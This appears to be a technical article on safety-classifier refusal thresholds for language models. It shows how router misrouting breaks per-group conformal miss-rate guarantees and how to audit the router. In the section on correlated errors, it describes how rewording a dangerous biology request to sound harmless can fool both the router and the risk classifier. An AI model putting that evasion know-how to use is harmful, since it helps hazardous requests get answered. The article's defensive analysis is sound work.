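# Safety thresholds chosen by an imperfect classifier: guarantees when the group is predicted

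## How routing and group thresholds work together

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually screen requests with a safety classifier, a smaller model that gives each request a risk score, S, based on how harmful it looks. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system refuses every request whose score is at or above it. A low threshold is called strict because the system refuses more requests, and a high one is called lenient.

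Some systems use a different threshold for each subject. A first classifier, the router, sorts each request into a group such as biology, cybersecurity or everyday questions, and the system applies that group's threshold. A developer can then promise that at most 1% of harmful biology requests get an answer, while applying looser thresholds to everything else. But this promise depends on two classifiers. The router makes mistakes, and some users will try to get their requests put in the wrong group.

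### Why thresholds differ between domains

A filter fails when it allows an answer that helps someone write a rude message or one that helps someone spread a disease, but preventing the second justifies more false positives. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic accepted a high number of false positives among biology questions, and sent the blocked requests to a less capable model, because misuse in that domain could be catastrophic. Applying the same strictness to every subject would impose those false positives on all users.

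Domains also differ in their base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. The base rate determines how many false alarms a given filter raises for each harmful request it catches. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. A filter that catches 90% of the phishing and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate mail raises about 450 true alarms and about 500 false ones. If it wrongly flags 1.5% instead, the false alarms rise to about 750. If phishing were ten times rarer, the original filter would raise 45 true alarms and still about 500 false ones. A cut-off that is tolerable where harmful requests are common can therefore produce almost nothing but false alarms where they are rare.

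### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for help growing a dangerous bacterium. The request meets the definition of biology in the developer's written policy, so its true group, G, is biology. The system does not have access to G, so it chooses a threshold using the router's output, the routed group Ĝ. Say the strict threshold for biology is 0.2, the lenient threshold for ordinary requests is 0.7, and the request's risk score is 0.4. With the same text and score, the system refuses the request if the router assigns it to biology, because 0.4 is above 0.2, and answers it if the router assigns it to the ordinary group, because 0.4 is below 0.7.

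The answer in the second case is a miss. A group's miss rate is the share of its harmful requests that the system answers. The opposite error is a false refusal, where the system refuses a harmless request or hands it to a weaker model. Handing a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it is called fallback. Fallback on a harmless request is still a false refusal, but it hurts the user less than an outright refusal.

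The misrouting rate of a true group is the share of its harmful requests that the router sends to another group. The confusion matrix has a row for each true group and a column for each routed group, and each entry shows how often the router sends requests from that true group to that routed group.

### From a target to a threshold

A developer who wants a 1% miss rate could score some known harmful requests and set the cut-off so that 1% of them fall below it, but that cut-off may not give the same rate on new cases. Bista and colleagues used scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to tune thresholds for the opposite error, aiming to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. On new emails, the tuned threshold flagged 4.0% of the legitimate ones, partly because the model returned only 11 distinct scores, which left few places to set the cut-off.

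Split conformal prediction replaces the tuning with a small calculation that carries a guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it in a general form, where the output is a set of plausible labels. For a refusal threshold it comes down to sorting and counting:

1. Collect n harmful requests from the group, labelled and held out from the training of the classifier. This is the calibration set.
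2. Compute the risk score of each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the target miss rate α and compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.

A new harmful request from the same group then scores below the threshold, and so gets an answer, with probability at most α.

If n = 999 and α = 1%, then α(n + 1) = 10, so k = 10 and the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among the 999 harmful examples. Suppose a new request is ranked with these examples from lowest score to highest. If nothing sets it apart from them, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places. The system answers it only if it scores below the threshold, which means it must land in one of the first ten places, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000. In general the chance is k/(n + 1), which is at most α because k is rounded down.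 Ties don't break the guarantee, since the system refuses a request whose score equals the threshold. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) also starts from this argument about ranks.

The argument does not depend on how the classifier works or how its scores are distributed. However, the guarantee covers only misses, not false refusals. If the classifier returned random numbers, the recipe would still achieve a 1% miss rate, but only by refusing about 99% of all requests, including harmless ones. As Angelopoulos and Bates stress, the guarantee always holds, but its usefulness depends on the score.

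The same limit applies when the threshold is set to bound false alarms. When Bista and colleagues did this by calibrating on legitimate emails, the Claude filter's false-alarm rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, inside the target, but the share of phishing and spam it caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, whose scores took only ten values, the catch rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Because a threshold guarantees a bound on only one type of error, the developer has to choose which one to bound and then measure the other.

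A guarantee about misses requires a calibration set that contains only harmful requests. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) do this in *Conf-Guard* for a filter that tracks a whole conversation and ends it when a score crosses a threshold. They calibrate on malicious conversations alone, so their guarantee bounds the share of attacks that succeed, which they point out is much stronger than a guarantee about a random conversation. For example, if one request in 200 is harmful, even a system that answers every request meets the guarantee that "at most 1% of all requests are harmful and answered".

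### How many examples a 1% promise needs

With 99 harmful examples, α(n + 1) is exactly 1, so the threshold is the lowest score in the set. With 98, α(n + 1) is 0.99, which rounds down to 0. No score has rank 0, so the threshold must be below every possible score to maintain the guarantee, and the system refuses everything in the group. In general, the smallest miss rate that can be guaranteed with n examples is 1/(n + 1).

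*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows that this limit isn't specific to one recipe for choosing thresholds. Suppose a rule takes 98 harmful examples, ignores their order, and picks a threshold that lets at least some scores through. Now suppose we add a harmful request that scores below that threshold, shuffle all 99, and treat the last one as the new request. One time in 99, the new request is the low-scoring one we added. The rule then has its original 98 examples and picks the same threshold, so the system answers the harmful request. That makes the miss rate at least 1 in 99, which is more than the 1% allowed. A guarantee that assumes nothing about the scores must hold for this collection of requests too, so the rule can't provide one. The result doesn't rule out methods that borrow data from other groups or use outside information, but those methods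 must assume something about how the groups relate.

Just above the limit, the threshold is valid but stricter than necessary. From 99 examples up to 198, k stays at 1 and the threshold stays at the lowest score in the set. With 198 examples, the actual miss rate is 1 in 199, about half of what the developer asked for, and more harmless users are refused as a result.

The categories people most want to protect often have too few calibration examples. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that fill in the fields of a tool call, such as the account and amount of a payment, and sets a separate threshold for each type of field. Credential fields appeared between 0 and 22 times in a calibration set, and their smallest certifiable error rate, averaged over repeated splits, ranged from 6.7% for one language model to 63.6% for another. Because these counts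 were too small to guarantee a 1% error rate, the method pools such rare fields with other high-risk ones. Zhang and colleagues report that their guarantee held in tests with as few as 15 malicious conversations, which is consistent with the rule, since 15 examples can support any target of 6.25% or more.

### What "probability at most 1%" means

The 1% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new requests. A developer usually calibrates once, and an unlucky draw of 999 examples gives a threshold that is too lenient. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the long-run error rate for one fixed calibration set, assuming independent draws and no ties. For n = 999 and k = 10, the miss rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The miss rate is above 1% in roughly 46% of draws, and above 1.5% in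 about 7%.

The "at most 1%" guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so it may not hold for the particular system that is running. The stronger guarantee in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) is that the missed-attack rate stays at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. With 999 examples, α = 1% and δ = 5%, a developer gets this guarantee by using the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. This makes the threshold stricter and causes more false refusals. The rest of this discussion uses the average version because it is simpler and because routing errors affect both versions in the same way.

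Both versions also need an assumption about where the new request comes from. The ranking argument treated it as equally likely to land in any place in the line. This holds if the requests are exchangeable, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains informally as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. Here, it means that if someone shuffled the new request in with the calibration requests, you couldn't tell from the scores which one was new. Requests are exchangeable if they are drawn independently from the same source, or at random without replacement from one finite pile.

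The assumption requires only that conversations be exchangeable with one another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a developer who picks attackers at random from a pool and lets each try to break the model over a whole conversation. Each attacker can adapt in any way from one message to the next without violating the assumption.

The guarantee can fail when the attacks change. Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, and the guarantee held in most cases but not all. Bista and colleagues calculated how much such a shift weakens their false-alarm guarantee, and the same reasoning applies to misses. If the calibration requests and the new ones differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations), the bound weakens from α to α + ε. A shift of 3 percentage points turns a 1% guarantee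 into a 4% guarantee, but the developer rarely knows ε.

### One threshold for each group

So far there has been a single group. A developer with several groups could pool all the harmful requests, calibrate one threshold and promise a 1% miss rate overall. The promise would hold, but one group could still have a much higher miss rate. If a group makes up a share p of the harmful requests, an overall rate of α allows a rate as high as α/p inside that group, because all the misses may fall there. In the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied, the fields that name a recipient or destination were about 12% of all fields, so an overall budget of 1% could permit errors in about 8% of them. On one of their benchmarks, a controller with an overall budget of 10% let through only 2.9% violations in total, but it let through every attacked destination field.

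The remedy is to run the recipe separately in each group: collect harmful biology requests and compute a biology threshold from them, then do the same for the ordinary group, each with its own target. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter whose canvases are divided into rectangles. The resulting guarantee is group-conditional coverage, meaning that the error rate holds within each group and not only on average. In symbols, with t_g for the threshold of group g and α_g for its target,

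P(S < t_g | the request is harmful and G = g) ≤ α_g.

The same proof works for each group. If all the requests are exchangeable, then the biology requests are exchangeable among themselves, and the ranking argument holds with n replaced by the number of harmful biology examples. The 99-example minimum therefore applies to each group with a 1% target, however much data the other groups have. The groups must also not overlap, as Gibbs and colleagues note, because a request in two groups would have two thresholds.

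The system must also know which group the new case belongs to, a condition that is easy to miss because the classic applications meet it automatically. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, used per-group calibration to give predictions equally reliable error bars across protected groups, such as those defined by sex or race. Their data include the protected attribute for every person, both in the calibration set and in new cases, so the procedure can use it to look up the matching threshold.

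Angelopoulos and Bates also cover a version where the category is unknown at the moment of prediction, for example whether a scan shows cancer. The method tries each category in turn, compares the case with that category's threshold, and returns every category that fits. This works because the output may be a list. A refusal system must either answer or refuse, so to use group thresholds it has to choose a single threshold for each case.

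Human reviewers can determine the true group G of each calibration example by reading it against the policy, so the developer computes t_g from requests whose true group is g. For a live request, the system has only the router's prediction, Ĝ, so it refuses when S reaches t_Ĝ, the threshold for the predicted group. If the router never erred, this would always be the threshold for the request's true group.

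### The example used throughout

The following figures are invented and stay the same from here on. A system receives 1,000 harmful requests. Under the policy's definition, 100 are biology requests and 900 are ordinary. The developer targets a miss rate of at most 1% for biology requests and 10% for ordinary ones, and has calibrated a strict threshold for the biology group and a lenient one for the ordinary group. The router handles the requests as follows.

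| True group | Routed to biology | Routed to ordinary | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

In the confusion matrix for harmful requests, the router misroutes 10% of biology requests (10 of 100) and 5% of ordinary requests (45 of 900). Because there are nine times as many ordinary requests, a third of the harmful requests it sends to biology (45 of 135) are ordinary, even though the router is decent by most standards.

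Harmful biology requests pass the strict threshold 1% of the time, as the calibration intended. They pass the lenient threshold 30% of the time, three times the 10% target for ordinary requests. This gap is plausible because the developer calibrated the lenient threshold on ordinary harmful requests, many of them openly hostile, while a dangerous biology question can be worded like a laboratory manual and get only a modest risk score.

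The developer has followed the recipe correctly in both groups and wants to publish the statement "at most 1% of harmful biology requests get through". Of the harmful requests, 100 are biology under the policy and the router classifies 135 as biology, but only 90 are in both sets. For which group does the 1% promise hold?

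## What a routing error does to the guarantee

In the system as built, the calibration doesn't guarantee the 1% rate for either the biology requests or the requests routed to biology. The strict threshold would let through 1% of the harmful biology requests if all 100 faced it, but ten face the lenient threshold. All 135 requests routed to biology face the strict threshold, but 45 of them are ordinary requests, and the calibration set contained only biology requests.

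### Being biology and being routed to biology

In the guarantee "at most 1% of harmful biology requests get through," a "biology request" can mean one that meets the policy's definition (G = biology) or one that the router sends to biology (Ĝ = biology). A regulator would assume the first meaning, but the guarantee is much easier to establish under the second.

In fact the developer can guarantee it with no knowledge of the router's accuracy. Mondrian calibration, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* presents it, works for any division into groups that a fixed function computes from the data point, and a router is such a function. The developer sorts the harmful calibration examples by the router's output instead of the reviewers' labels and runs the same recipe in each pile. As long as nobody trained the router on those examples, the result is

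P(S < t_h | the request is harmful and Ĝ = h) ≤ α_h for every routed group h.

The guarantee for each predicted group holds even if the router is useless. Suppose the router sends all 1,000 harmful requests to the ordinary group. The biology guarantee holds trivially because no harmful requests are routed to biology. The ordinary group's 10% target allows 100 misses, which could be exactly the harmful biology requests. The system would then meet both targets while answering every harmful biology request.

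People also mix up the two readings when they report a classifier's accuracy. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compares race guessed from names and addresses with self-reported race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters. It gives the accuracy for Black voters as 73.9%, which is the share of people labelled Black who had reported being Black. The share of Black voters labelled Black, from the same table, is only 64.7%. In the running example, the second share is the larger one. The router correctly labels 90% of the harmful biology requests, but only 67% of the harmful requests it labels biology are biology requests.

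### Adding up the misses by route

Every harmful request takes exactly one route, so a group's misses are the sum of its misses on each route. With all probabilities taken over harmful requests,

P(miss | G = g) = Σ_h P(Ĝ = h | G = g) × P(S < t_h | G = g, Ĝ = h).

The first factor comes from the confusion matrix. The second is the miss rate of group-g requests on route h. The formula is exact and requires no assumptions about either classifier.

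It's easy to put the wrong numbers into the second factor. The figures fixed earlier, 1% below the strict threshold and 30% below the lenient one, are rates for all 100 harmful biology requests, wherever the router sends them. The formula needs the strict rate for the 90 requests on the biology route and the lenient rate for the ten on the ordinary route. These match the overall rates if the router and the risk score err independently given the true group, so that a misrouted biology request is no more likely than any other biology request to get a low score. In that case the miss rate is

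0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 30% = 0.9% + 3.0% = 3.9%.

The resulting miss rate is almost four times the promised rate, even though the router sends 90% of these requests to the right threshold. Most of the misses come from the ten misrouted requests, which tightening the strict threshold doesn't affect. Even if the strict threshold refused every biology request that reached it, the miss rate would still be 3%.

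Without independence, the ten misrouted requests might pass the lenient threshold 80% of the time. If the biology route still passes 1%, the miss rate is 0.9% + 8.0% = 8.9%. The confusion matrix and the overall 30% pass rate stay the same if eight of the ten misrouted requests score below 0.7 and so do 22 of the other 90. The system refuses most of those 22 because they face the strict threshold. A developer who has only the confusion matrix and the two overall pass rates therefore can't tell a 3.9% miss rate from an 8.9% one.

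### Two elementary bounds

The developer can still put an upper bound on the miss rate without knowing how the errors overlap. There are two bounds, depending on which labels the developer used for calibration, and both follow from the basic rules of probability in a line or two.

Take first the system as described, with thresholds calibrated on true groups. A harmful request from group g can get an answer only if its score is below its own group's threshold, t_g, or if the router gave it a higher threshold than t_g. Calibration limits the first event to a probability of α_g, and the second is misrouting towards a more lenient threshold. The chance that at least one of them happens is no more than the sum:

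P(miss | G = g) ≤ α_g + P(t_Ĝ > t_g | G = g).  (1)

For biology this gives 1% + 10% = 11%. For the ordinary group it gives 10%, the original target, because no threshold is more lenient than the ordinary one. The 45 ordinary harmful requests that the router sends to biology face a stricter threshold than they should, which can only reduce misses. When the router sends harmless ordinary requests to biology, the stricter threshold can cause false refusals, which a confusion matrix for harmful requests doesn't show.

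Bound (1) depends on the order of the thresholds, which can differ from the order of the targets. Suppose the developer lowered the ordinary group's target to 1%, the same as biology's. Because harmful ordinary requests tend to score high, the group's new threshold might be 0.5, still far above biology's 0.2. A misrouted biology request would then still get a more lenient threshold than its own.

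The other bound applies if the developer calibrated on routed groups, so that each routed group meets its own target. The true groups can share out the permitted misses in any way. On route h, the misses from group g can't exceed the number of group-g requests on that route, and they can't exceed the total number of misses the target permits there. Taking the smaller limit on each route and dividing by the size of group g gives

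P(miss | G = g) ≤ Σ_h min{ P(Ĝ = h | G = g), α_h × P(Ĝ = h) / P(G = g) }.  (2)

In the example, the 135 harmful requests routed to biology may include 1.35 misses on average, all of which could be true biology requests. The 865 routed to ordinary may include 86.5 misses, and these could include all ten biology requests on that route. The worst case is therefore 11.35 misses per 100 biology requests, even though both routed groups exactly meet their targets.

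The same calculation for the ordinary group gives a worst case of at most 87.85 misses in 900, or 9.8%, which is within its 10% target. The small group can exceed its target because the 86.5 misses permitted among requests routed to the ordinary group are many times the number of small-group requests routed there.

| What happens to the ten misrouted biology requests | Misses per 100 harmful biology requests |
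| --- | --- |
| 30% pass the lenient threshold (independent errors) | 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 |
| 80% pass (correlated errors) | 0.9 + 8 = 8.9 |
| All pass, thresholds calibrated on true groups, bound (1) | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| All pass, thresholds calibrated on routed groups, bound (2) | 1.35 + 10 = 11.35 |

### Why the two classifiers tend to fail on the same requests

The independent case is the most favorable in the table and probably the least realistic, because the router and the risk classifier use the same text. A request that names a pathogen and asks how to make it spread gives both of them clear evidence. If someone rewords it as a question about keeping a culture alive in a warm room, the router is less likely to choose biology and the risk classifier is less likely to detect harm. The two classifiers tend to treat the same text as ordinary, so a person who rewrites a request until it looks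 harmless may change both outputs at once.

Classifiers rely on surface cues of this kind. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation models, includes the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slur or profanity, and the language model OLMo-2-7B did not flag it, although two other models did. Dedicated filters also miss many of the benchmark's harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Compared with these figures, the 30% in the running example is not unreasonably high.

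The overlap between two classifiers' errors has a simple formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it for pairs of language models that judge the same claims, but it holds for any two yes-or-no events. If the events have probabilities p and q and correlation ρ, then

P(both) = pq + ρ √(p(1 − p)) √(q(1 − q)).

For a harmful biology request, let p = 0.10 be the chance of misrouting and q = 0.30 the chance of a score below the lenient threshold. If the two events are independent, the chance that both happen is pq = 3%, and each 0.1 of correlation between them adds about 1.4 percentage points. The 80% pass rate in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36.

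Correlations of that size are common between language models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets and found average error correlations between 0.25 and 0.42, depending on how they extracted the models' judgements and whether the two models came from the same family. If the errors of a router and a risk score were this correlated, the biology miss rate in the example would be between 7.3% and 9.7%. This is only an illustration, since those models all judged whether claims were true, while a router and a risk classifier do different tasks, which may lower the correlation. They may also share a base model or training data, which would probably raise it.

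There is only weak evidence that buying the two classifiers from different suppliers helps. With one type of probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations), Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates varied so much from pair to pair that this variation outweighed the gain from diversity.

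Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the study found no publicly stated relationship between them. Two better classifiers would make fewer mistakes in total, but a larger share of those mistakes might coincide.

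The closest evidence from safety systems concerns the opposite error, refusing harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) combines seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. If the defences made this error independently, at least one would refuse 81% of the harmless test prompts. When they were tested separately, at least one refused 60%, so they were rejecting many of the same prompts. The study attributes part of the association between defences to some requests being harder to judge than others. When all seven ran together, they refused 83% because they interacted, so multiplying rates from separate tests can be misleading. For a routed system, it is safest to measure the second factor in the decomposition with the router and thresholds in place.

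The correlation could also be negative. If a user rants about killing people and mentions a toxin in passing, the router might classify the request as ordinary violent talk, but its hostility would give it a high risk score and the lenient threshold would catch it. If most misrouted biology requests were like this, fewer than 30% of them would pass and the miss rate would be below 3.9%. This pattern seems less likely among people with serious intentions, who have good reason to avoid sounding hostile.

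### The same problem in fairness research

The theory behind these calculations comes largely from research on fairness, where the groups are people of different races or sexes. In the United States, lenders are not allowed to collect an applicant's race for most loans other than mortgages, so auditors predict it from surname and address. The predicted race corresponds to the routed group, but the auditor wants to know about the true race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, mention that a federal regulator used such predictions in a case over car loans that ended in a $98 million settlement.

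Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor with two separate datasets, one linking names and addresses to loan decisions and the other linking them to race. They prove that the true gap in approval rates between two races is generally impossible to determine from these datasets, even with unlimited data, unless names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the decision. The datasets give only the row and column totals of a two-by-two table of race and decision, which leave one number inside the table undetermined.

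The running example is missing the same information. Of 100 harmful biology requests, ten are misrouted and 30 score below the lenient threshold. The number that do both could be anything from zero to ten, so the miss rate could be anything from 1% to 11%. The minimum is 1% rather than zero because requests that score below even the strict threshold get an answer on any route. The Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality, a classical result, gives such ranges, and the "min" in bound (2) is its upper bound.

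The 3.9% comes from assuming independence, which reduces the range to a single figure. Kallus and colleagues prove the matching result for their setting but advise caution, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture everything that connects race with a lending decision. They prefer to report the whole range. Its width depends on the quality of the predictor. In their case studies, genetic data gave narrow ranges for a question about drug dosing, while location and income gave wide ones for mortgages. The developer of a refusal system is better placed than these auditors because it can run both classifiers on the same labelled requests and count the overlap.

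Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) show in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that if a constraint holds for the noisy groups, its violation in a true group is at most the total variation distance between that group and its noisy counterpart. The theorem requires a metric whose value differs by at most 1 between any two cases. A miss rate meets this requirement because each request counts as 0 or 1.

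In the example, true biology and routed biology differ most in the probability that a request is ordinary, which is 0 in the true group and 45/135 in the routed group, so the distance is 1/3. If the routed biology group meets its 1% target, the theorem limits the miss rate for true biology to about 34%. This limit is valid but three times as large as bound (2), because the theorem covers every possible metric at every level. A gap of 1/3 would arise only if the system answered all the biology requests, including the 90 on the strict route, which the 1% target for that route rules out.

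Wang and colleagues also offer a shortcut: the distance is at most the group's misrouting rate, which is much easier to estimate. It would give 1% + 10% = 11% here. But the shortcut requires the true and routed groups to be the same size, and here they have 100 and 135 members. The actual distance is 1/3, not 10%, and the worst case under calibration on routed groups is 11.35%, so a developer who published 11% on this basis would be wrong. The error is small in this example, but it grows with the number of harmful ordinary requests that the router sends to biology. (Bound (1) also gives 11%, but for thresholds calibrated on true groups, where it needs no condition on group sizes.)

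In one experiment, they trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with a constraint on its true positive rate in each of three racial groups. Then they changed the race labels of 10% to 50% of the people at random. The model still satisfied the constraint for the groups defined by the noisy labels, but its violations for the true groups grew with the noise. With correct labels, the model could satisfy the constraint with an error rate of 14.6%, compared with 14.5% for an unconstrained model, so the failure came from the labels rather than from a conflict between fairness and accuracy.

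Noisy group labels can still be better than none. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, study a standard correction that adjusts a classifier's outputs until two groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. They prove that fitting the correction with noisy group labels never makes the gap between the groups larger if two conditions hold. First, the labelling error rates of the two groups must add up to no more than 100%, a weak requirement that the router's 10% and 5% would easily meet. Second, the labelling errors must be independent of the classifier's predictions, given the true group and the true outcome.

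The independence condition is the one that matters for routing. In the paper's results, where the labelling errors fell seems to have mattered more than how many there were. In its counterexample, the only people with wrong group labels are members of one group whom the classifier had wrongly rejected. They make up about 5% of that group's qualified members, yet the correction increases the gap in true positive rates from 5 percentage points to about 6. In a test on real data, predicting people's gender from two personality scores gave the wrong answer 40% of the time, but the correction still reduced the gaps for most of the outcomes tested. When labels were altered only for people whom the classifier had misjudged, a moderate amount of noise made the gap on the census data far larger.

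Their theorem doesn't transfer directly to a refusal system, because it assumes that only the training labels are noisy and that the true group is known when the system makes a decision. A router has to predict the group at that point. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) addresses this harder case for a different fairness criterion, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. It finds that predicting the group and then applying that group's correction generally fails. In the paper's illustration, this left the gap between the groups about as large as it was with no correction. Other recent work tightens the bounds, and *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) extends them to calibration errors across overlapping groups.

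The study of North Carolina voters shows how correlated errors can distort an audit as well as a decision. Xin and colleagues prove that a regression on predicted race estimates a weighted mixture of the true groups' effects, with weights from the confusion matrix. They matched the voters to local car insurance premiums. By self-reported race, the average monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mixing alone would have shrunk this gap to $1.71, but the gap they measured with predicted race was $3.42. The prediction errors and the premiums both depended on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, so using predicted race exaggerated the disparity instead of hiding part of it.

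The mixture formula also explains why a developer who monitors miss rates by routed group could overlook the problem in the running example. Only ten of the 865 harmful requests routed to ordinary are biology requests. If the other 855 pass the lenient threshold 10% of the time, the miss rate of the routed ordinary group is 10.2% with independent errors and 10.8% when 80% of the misrouted biology requests pass. The same change raises the miss rate for true biology requests from 3.9% to 8.9%.

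## Measuring the router's errors before and after launch

Every calculation so far assumed a 10% misrouting rate. A developer has to estimate this rate from labelled requests, and any error in the estimate directly affects bound (1), where misrouting accounts for ten of the eleven percentage points.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong number

The router in the running example puts 945 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the right group, an accuracy of 94.5%. A router that sent everything to the ordinary group would be 90% accurate, even though it would misroute every harmful biology request. The gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on harmful biology requests is wider in live traffic, because most requests there are harmless and unrelated to biology.

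The bound needs the misrouting rate for biology, measured only on harmful requests. Adding thousands of harmless homework questions would make the router look better than it is, because they are easy to recognise as biology and nobody has a reason to disguise them.

In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained a self-harm classifier on Reddit posts, then ran it on 20,000 logged prompts and responses from language models. Accuracy rose from 97.15% to 99.35%, but recall, the share of self-harm texts that the classifier caught, fell from 96.03% to 35.96%. The figures for the logged texts correspond to 32 of 89 self-harm texts caught and 74 false alarms. A classifier that never flagged anything would have been more accurate, with 89 errors instead of 131.

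The same problem arises in law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the word should be read as precision and recall. They built a simple keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate on a set of news comments but removed only a third of the toxic ones. A router's accuracy would be equally uninformative to a regulator.

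### The audit as a procedure

1. Write a definition of each group. Have two reviewers apply it separately to the same requests, and revise it until they agree.
2. Draw a sample of harmful requests that played no part in training the router or calibrating the thresholds.
3. Have reviewers label the true group of each request without seeing the router's output.
4. Run the deployed router on the sample, with the same preprocessing that live requests get. Record the routed group, the risk score and the final decision.
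5. For each true group, count where its requests went, and report an upper confidence limit beside each rate.

The policy has to settle in advance which group an ambiguous request belongs to. A request for a program that orders DNA from a supplier, for example, could count as biology, cybersecurity or neither. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, had three language models label 32,460 conversations using 15 categories of harm. The models disagreed on 12,327, or 38%, which then went to human annotators. More than a third of the unsafe conversations fell into several categories. If an audit assigns each request one true group, the policy therefore needs a priority rule, such as counting any request that meets the biology definition as biology, even if it also meets others.

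Overall agreement between reviewers can mislead in the same way as accuracy, because reviewers will agree about most ordinary requests. A better check is to take the requests that at least one reviewer labeled biology and calculate the share that both did. If that share is 80%, the reviewers disagree on a fifth of these requests, which is twice the misrouting rate the audit is meant to measure.

An audit should have a third reviewer decide the disputed requests, because dropping them removes the borderline cases, where a classifier probably makes most of its mistakes. Zhang and Ren kept only texts on which all five of their annotators agreed, which gave them clean labels but excluded those cases.

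### How many requests the audit needs

Suppose the developer wants to show that the misrouting rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the router would get n harmful biology requests in a row right with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, where it is 4.95%. So 299 requests without an error show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. (Calibration could start from 99 examples because its 1% is an average over possible calibration sets, while an audit concerns one particular router.)

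Even a router with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would usually fail this test, because it would handle 299 requests without an error only 22% of the time. A developer who wants to allow for one error needs 473 requests, or 628 to allow for two. The developer has to choose the number beforehand, because adding requests until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level.

For a router like the one in the running example, the aim is to estimate a rate near 10%. The usual approximation for estimating a rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence is

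n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

With p = 0.10 and d = 0.02, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 requests, the same figure Wei and colleagues list. They list 9,508 requests for estimating a 1% rate to within 0.2 points.

The upper limit matters more than the estimate because it is the figure the developer can defend in public. If the 10% estimate came only from the 100 harmful biology requests in the running example, the exact 95% upper limit would be 16.4%, and bound (1) would rise from 11% to 17.4%. With 87 errors in 865 requests, the limit is 11.9% and the bound is 12.9%, so the developer can promise more even though the router is no better.

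These limits hold for one cell of the confusion matrix at a time. For a 95% chance that two limits are both right, each needs 97.5% confidence, which raises the required sample size from 299 to 368. The required sample size grows further with many groups, but the developer can avoid most of the increase by merging cells, because bound (1) depends on a single rate, the total share of biology requests that go to any more lenient group.

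The fourth step also estimates how many misrouted requests pass the lenient threshold, but less precisely. A sample of 865 contains only about 87 misrouted requests, which is enough to measure a 30% pass rate to within about ten percentage points.

### Sampling when harmful requests are rare

The developer can get harmful biology requests by having experts write them or by searching live traffic. Written requests are cheap and the developer knows their true group, but they only cover what the experts thought of. Live traffic contains the requests people actually send, but almost all of them are harmless.

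Suppose the router sent 100,000 requests to the ordinary route, including the ten harmful biology requests. A random sample of 2,000 would contain 0.2 of the ten on average. Stratified sampling can find more with the same number of reviews. The developer has another model score all 100,000 requests for biological content, and reviewers read 1,000 of the 5,000 highest-scoring requests and 1,000 of the other 95,000. If eight of the ten are among the 5,000, reviewers will find 1.6 of those eight on average, eight times as many as the random sample would contain.

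Reviewers have now read the top layer much more heavily than the rest, so the developer must reweight. Each harmful biology request found in the top layer stands for five, and each one found in the bottom layer stands for 95. In general, if layer h holds N_h of the N requests and reviewers find a share p_h in their sample from it, the estimated share for the whole route is

Σ_h (N_h / N) × p_h.

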